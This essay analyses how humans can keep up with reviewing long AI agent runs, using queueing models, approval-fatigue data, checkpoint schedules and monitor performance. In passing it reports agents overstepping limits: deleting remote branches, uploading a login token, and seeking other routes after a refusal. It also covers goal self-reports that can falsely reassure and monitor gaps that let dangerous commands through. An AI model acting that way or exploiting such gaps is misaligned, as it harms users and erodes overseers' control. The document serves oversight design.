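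Asking an agent what it is trying to do is an easy check, but it may work less well than it used to. In Arike and colleagues' tests, the goals agents stated at the end matched their behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. But several of the newer models Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal but still failed to act on it, so their answers could have been falsely reassuring.

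Lost instructions should be the easiest kind of drift to catch, because the evidence is in the summaries. A session with compactions has about four summaries on average, far less to read than several hundred steps. A program could do the first pass, since a simple keyword search in Chen's study matched an AI judge's verdict on whether a rule had survived 83% of the time. Checking the summaries would show that a rule was missing before the agent had a chance to break it.

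## What do long runs do to the work of review?

If long runs take longer to review, a few of them can delay the review of all the others. The delay can be large even when the average review is short. Reviewers who fall behind also tend to check less, so long runs probably make review less thorough as well as slower.

### One reviewer, one queue

Suppose runs finish at random times, at an average rate λ, and one person reviews them in order of arrival. Let S be the length of a review and ρ = λ·E[S] the share of time the reviewer is busy. A finished run waits for any review in progress to end and for the runs ahead of it to be reviewed.

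With probability ρ there is a review in progress. It is more likely to be a long one, for the same reason that somebody who looks in at a random moment tends to find a long run. Its remaining time averages E[S²]/(2E[S]), which contributes λ·E[S²]/2 to the wait. If W is the mean wait, λW runs are ahead on average, and reviewing them takes ρW. So W = λ·E[S²]/2 + ρW, which gives the *Pollaczek–Khinchine formula*:

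W = λ·E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)).

With 10 runs an hour and 5 minutes per review, the reviewer is busy five-sixths of the time. If every review takes exactly 5 minutes, the mean wait is 12.5 minutes. If review times are exponential, the mean wait is 25 minutes. If their variance is ten times the squared mean, the mean squared review time, E[S²], is 11 × 25 = 275, and the mean wait is about 137 minutes. The total amount of reviewing is the same in all three cases. To reduce the 137-minute wait to 25 minutes, the reviewer could accept only 5.7 runs an hour and would be idle just over half the time.

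If review times follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent α of 2 or below, the mean squared review time, E[S²], is infinite, and so is the mean wait, however few runs arrive. Real reviewers give up at some point, and the mean wait depends heavily on when they do. With α = 1.5 and a mean review time of 5 minutes, capping reviews at eight hours gives a mean wait of 75 minutes. Capping them at one hour reduces it to 19 minutes, although this cuts short only about one review in 200.

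*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the formula to people who check AI output. It shows that AI can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the queue, because errors that reviewers miss come back as time-consuming rework. Long runs could have a similar effect. Suppose 95% of reviews take 2 minutes and 5% take 42. The average review takes 4 minutes, but the average wait is 23 minutes, compared with 12.5 when every review took 5.

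### Does a longer run take longer to review?

If review time is proportional to run length raised to a power β, and run length has a tail exponent of α, then review time has a tail exponent of α/β. With α = 1.5, the variance of review times is infinite only if β is at least 0.75.

*TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent records in which experts marked the errors, gives a rough idea of β. The experts took 30 to 40 minutes per record, although records averaged 617,000 tokens for software tasks and 287,000 for research questions. Even if length explains the whole difference between 30 and 40 minutes, β is only ln(40/30)/ln(617/287), or a little under 0.4. The exponent of 1.5 would then become about 4, and the queue would be fairly well behaved.

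This is weak evidence. The two kinds of task differ in more than length, and the experts earned a flat $12.66 per record, which gave them a reason to spend about the same time on each. They also can't have read everything. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, 287,000 tokens would take 15 hours to read. *SearchAuditor* (2026) treated end-to-end reading as prohibitively slow even for failed search runs that averaged 65,100 tokens, so it used Claude Opus 4.6 to suggest where the errors might be and asked people to check.

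So β may be low because people skim, in which case a long run gets a shallower review instead of a longer one. The review may also be less accurate. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of computer science students looked for the step that caused a long run to fail. They chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart.

Many reviewers read only the finished work, not the record of the run. For code, the finished work is usually a *pull request*, a proposed change that somebody must accept. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the number of comments and reviews rises with the size of the change. A 500-step run can end in a one-line change, which takes a minute to read and shows almost nothing about what the agent did to produce it.

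### How people oversee agents now

People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. In early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more turns. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in requires someone to be watching, which is hard to keep up for hours.

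People pay more attention to plans than to actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), in which people made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions.

Most prompts are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If real work is similar, the late steps of a long run get the least careful approval. But the testers weren't working on their own code, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less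 careful from the start.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. This is a problem for systems that use past approvals to decide what to allow next. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users turn it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

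The best evidence on overloaded code reviewers comes from a single software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) tracked 196,212 pull requests there as AI took over most of the coding. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold and reviewers 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

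Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts this kind of response. As a queue grows, each minute spent on one item delays more of the others, so it becomes rational to examine only the riskier items and to spend less time on those. The queueing formula assumes that review times don't change as the queue grows, so it probably overstates the delay from long runs, and it doesn't account for the lost scrutiny. The value of that scrutiny is uncertain. A study by He et al. found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but many defects never lead to a reversal.

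Evidence is mixed on whether AI-generated pull requests take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which people did 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no difference in rounds, though AI-authored changes took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found faster merging and more comments, but the differences were negligible. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests go unreviewed more often than people's, though the gap is narrowing. These figures describe pull requests, so they can't show whether long runs get more scrutiny than short ones.

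### Short reviews first, or long reviews in parts

In the example with reviews of 2 and 42 minutes, two changes can shorten the queue without another reviewer. The reviewer can take short reviews first, or the agent can stop at checkpoints so that the reviewer sees a long run in seven parts of 6 minutes each. The table gives mean waits in minutes.

| Arrangement | Short reviews | Long reviews | Average |
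|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Short reviews first | 11 | 34 | 12 |
| Long reviews in seven parts | 4 | 4 for each part | 4 |

Taking short reviews first helps most when the tail is heavy. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (Mitzenmacher and Shahout, 2025) simulates a server that is busy 80% of the time and can only roughly predict whether each job is short or long. With exponential job lengths, giving priority to jobs predicted to be short cuts the average time between arrival and completion from 5.0 to 3.8 times the average job length. With heavier-tailed job lengths (Weibull, shape 1/2), it falls from 13.0 to 6.7. Mistaking a long job for a short one does the most damage, because every job behind it has to wait. This mistake should be easier to avoid in a review queue, because the length of a finished run is already on record.

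Reviewing short runs first makes long runs wait longest, which may be the wrong order if their changes are already live. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends sorting by risk, with automated rules handling reversible actions and people reviewing irreversible or unfamiliar ones. It also recommends a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

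Splitting long reviews gives the shortest waits, but the last row of the table assumes that the parts arrive at unrelated times and that the reviewer can pick up each one where the last ended. If the reviewer needs 2 extra minutes each time to get back into the run, the mean wait rises to 9 minutes. The agent is also idle during each checkpoint, so even without the extra minutes, six checkpoints of about 10 minutes each (4 waiting, 6 in review) add an hour to the run.

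### Where to put a checkpoint

A checkpoint at step c interrupts a share S(c) of runs. If N runs start each hour and reviewers have time for K checks an hour, the checkpoint belongs at the step where S(c) = K/N. In the TraceLab logs, a checkpoint after 30 tool calls would interrupt about 10% of requests, and a checkpoint after 113 calls would interrupt about 1%.

If run lengths follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 10 steps and α = 1.5, 5% of runs reach step 74, and a quarter of all steps come after that point. If they follow an exponential distribution with the same mean of 30 steps, 5% of runs reach step 90, and only 5% of all steps come later. Reviewing every run that reaches its 5% point therefore takes the same number of checks in both cases, but with the heavy tail those checks come before five times as large a share of the work.

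Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how many steps remain in the run. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes of a reviewer's time and prevents harm equivalent to 0.05 minutes of that time for each remaining step. It is then worthwhile only if the run is expected to continue for more than 200 steps. Under the exponential distribution, the expected remainder is always 30 steps, so no check is worthwhile. Under the Pareto distribution, the expected remainder is twice the number of steps so far, so checks are worthwhile after step 100.

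Later checks can be evenly spaced or increasingly far apart. Under the same Pareto distribution, checking every 100 steps requires about 8 checks per 100 runs. Checking at steps 100, 200, 400 and so on requires about 5, but in a 5,000-step run the last check comes at step 3,200, which leaves the final 1,800 steps unchecked.

No such schedule catches the many decisive errors made in the first ten steps. Reviewing the plan might catch some of them, and users evidently read plans.

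### Sampling steps instead of runs

Reviewers who can't check every run often check a random sample. A random sample of 50 runs has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of including none of the longest 1%. If run lengths follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the longest 1% of runs contain 22% of all steps, so a random sample of 50 steps would include about 11 from those runs.

A reviewer who samples steps at random will draw more of them from long runs than from short ones. To estimate how many runs have a problem, the reviewer must therefore weight each sampled step by one over the length of its run. A step from a 1,000-step run then counts a hundredth as much as one from a 10-step run.

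The main problem with sampling individual steps is that reviewers lose context. A step may look fine unless the reviewer also sees the user's instructions and the steps around it, and gradual drift may not show up at all. Anthropic's sample of individual tool calls had the same limitation. Sampling by step also selects few steps from short runs, although one early action can do serious harm. A reasonable compromise is to group runs by length and sample whole runs from each group, with extra from the longest.

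### Summaries and model reviewers

Summaries give reviewers less to read but can hide errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but impactful errors when the display listed an agent's steps with summaries in between. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a model that reviews actions one at a time. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The models in *TRAIL*, which had to read the whole record, did worse on longer records. The difference may be partly because the *TRAIL* models date from 2025, but the design may matter too. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent's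 explanations can't influence its decisions.

Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions. Misses add up over a long run. If each dangerous action has an independent 11% chance of getting through, a run that attempts five has a 44% chance of completing at least one.

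False alarms also add up over a long run. The earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls and handed control back to a person after 20 blocks in one session. At that rate, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach the limit after about 5,000 calls. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route even after a refusal, which can feel like overreach to a user who objected to what the agent was trying to do and not just to one command.

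### Can anyone foresee a long run?

Agents are bad at predicting the length of their own runs, which makes it harder to schedule reviewers. When the models that Bai and colleagues tested predicted their token use before starting, they consistently underestimated it, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39.

Asking the model again during the run is of limited help. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded runs by five models in four settings, then replayed them and asked the same model at each turn how much more it would need. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the model underestimated more often than it overestimated. On SWE-bench, the best model's range contained the true figure only 44% of the time. In runs that would fail, models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and usually stopped doing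 so only in the last fifth.

A late warning still has some value. Stopping each run when the model first declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The first such declaration would also be a good time to call a reviewer.

A separate forecasting program may predict a run's token use better than the agent can. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained small statistical models on completed runs. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 144,000 tokens before the start and 80,000 during the run, partly because there was less left to predict. Across all their tests, the models were no better than the strongest alternative at the start, but their error was 28% lower once some calls had finished. The first checkpoint is therefore a better time than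 the start to estimate how much reviewing a run will need.

### Abandoned attempts

Restarts shorten individual runs but can leave reviewers with an incomplete record. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes cases of agents deleting remote branches and uploading an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. Restoring an agent's working files and starting again would not undo either action.

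In the earlier example, half the runs last 10 steps, half last 1,000, and the program restarts any run still unfinished at step 10. A task takes two attempts on average, so half of all steps belong to abandoned attempts. If the program saves only the successful attempt, reviewers see half of what the agent did. They see less than half of the harmful actions if those actions make an attempt more likely to fail. Reviewers also miss actions when the program runs attempts in parallel and saves only the winning one.

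Each task's record should include every attempt and the reason it ended. Reading every attempt would use up much of the time saved by restarting, but a reviewer could start with a list of actions that affected anything outside the working files, such as sending messages or changing databases. The record should also include the lengths of abandoned runs, as censored data.

### What a report on agents should give

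Readers can learn little about the longest runs from a mean and a median, so developers should also publish the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of run length, in steps and in working time, with the number of runs used to calculate them. In a Pareto tail, the exponent α is ln 10 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 99.9th percentile to the 99th. A ratio of 4.6 gives an exponent of 1.5, and a ratio of 10 gives an exponent of 1. The 90th percentile provides a rough check on whether a power law fits at all.

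Readers also need to know what share of runs a limit stopped. If a 500-step limit stops 2% of runs, the 99th percentile is 500 steps, however long those runs would have continued. Runs that ended in a user's interruption, a question or a restart need separate counts, because each distorts the tail differently.

The share of all steps that occur in the longest 1% of runs measures how concentrated the agent's activity is, and calculating it doesn't require fitting a curve. But in a sample of 1,000 runs, this share depends on only ten of them, so it needs either a larger sample or a stated margin of error.

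Applying the formula to reviewers requires the standard deviation of review times as well as the mean. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests tracking how long items have been in the queue, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. The share of planted errors caught is probably the most informative measure, since a high approval rate could mean either that the agent is reliable or that reviewers aren't reading its work.
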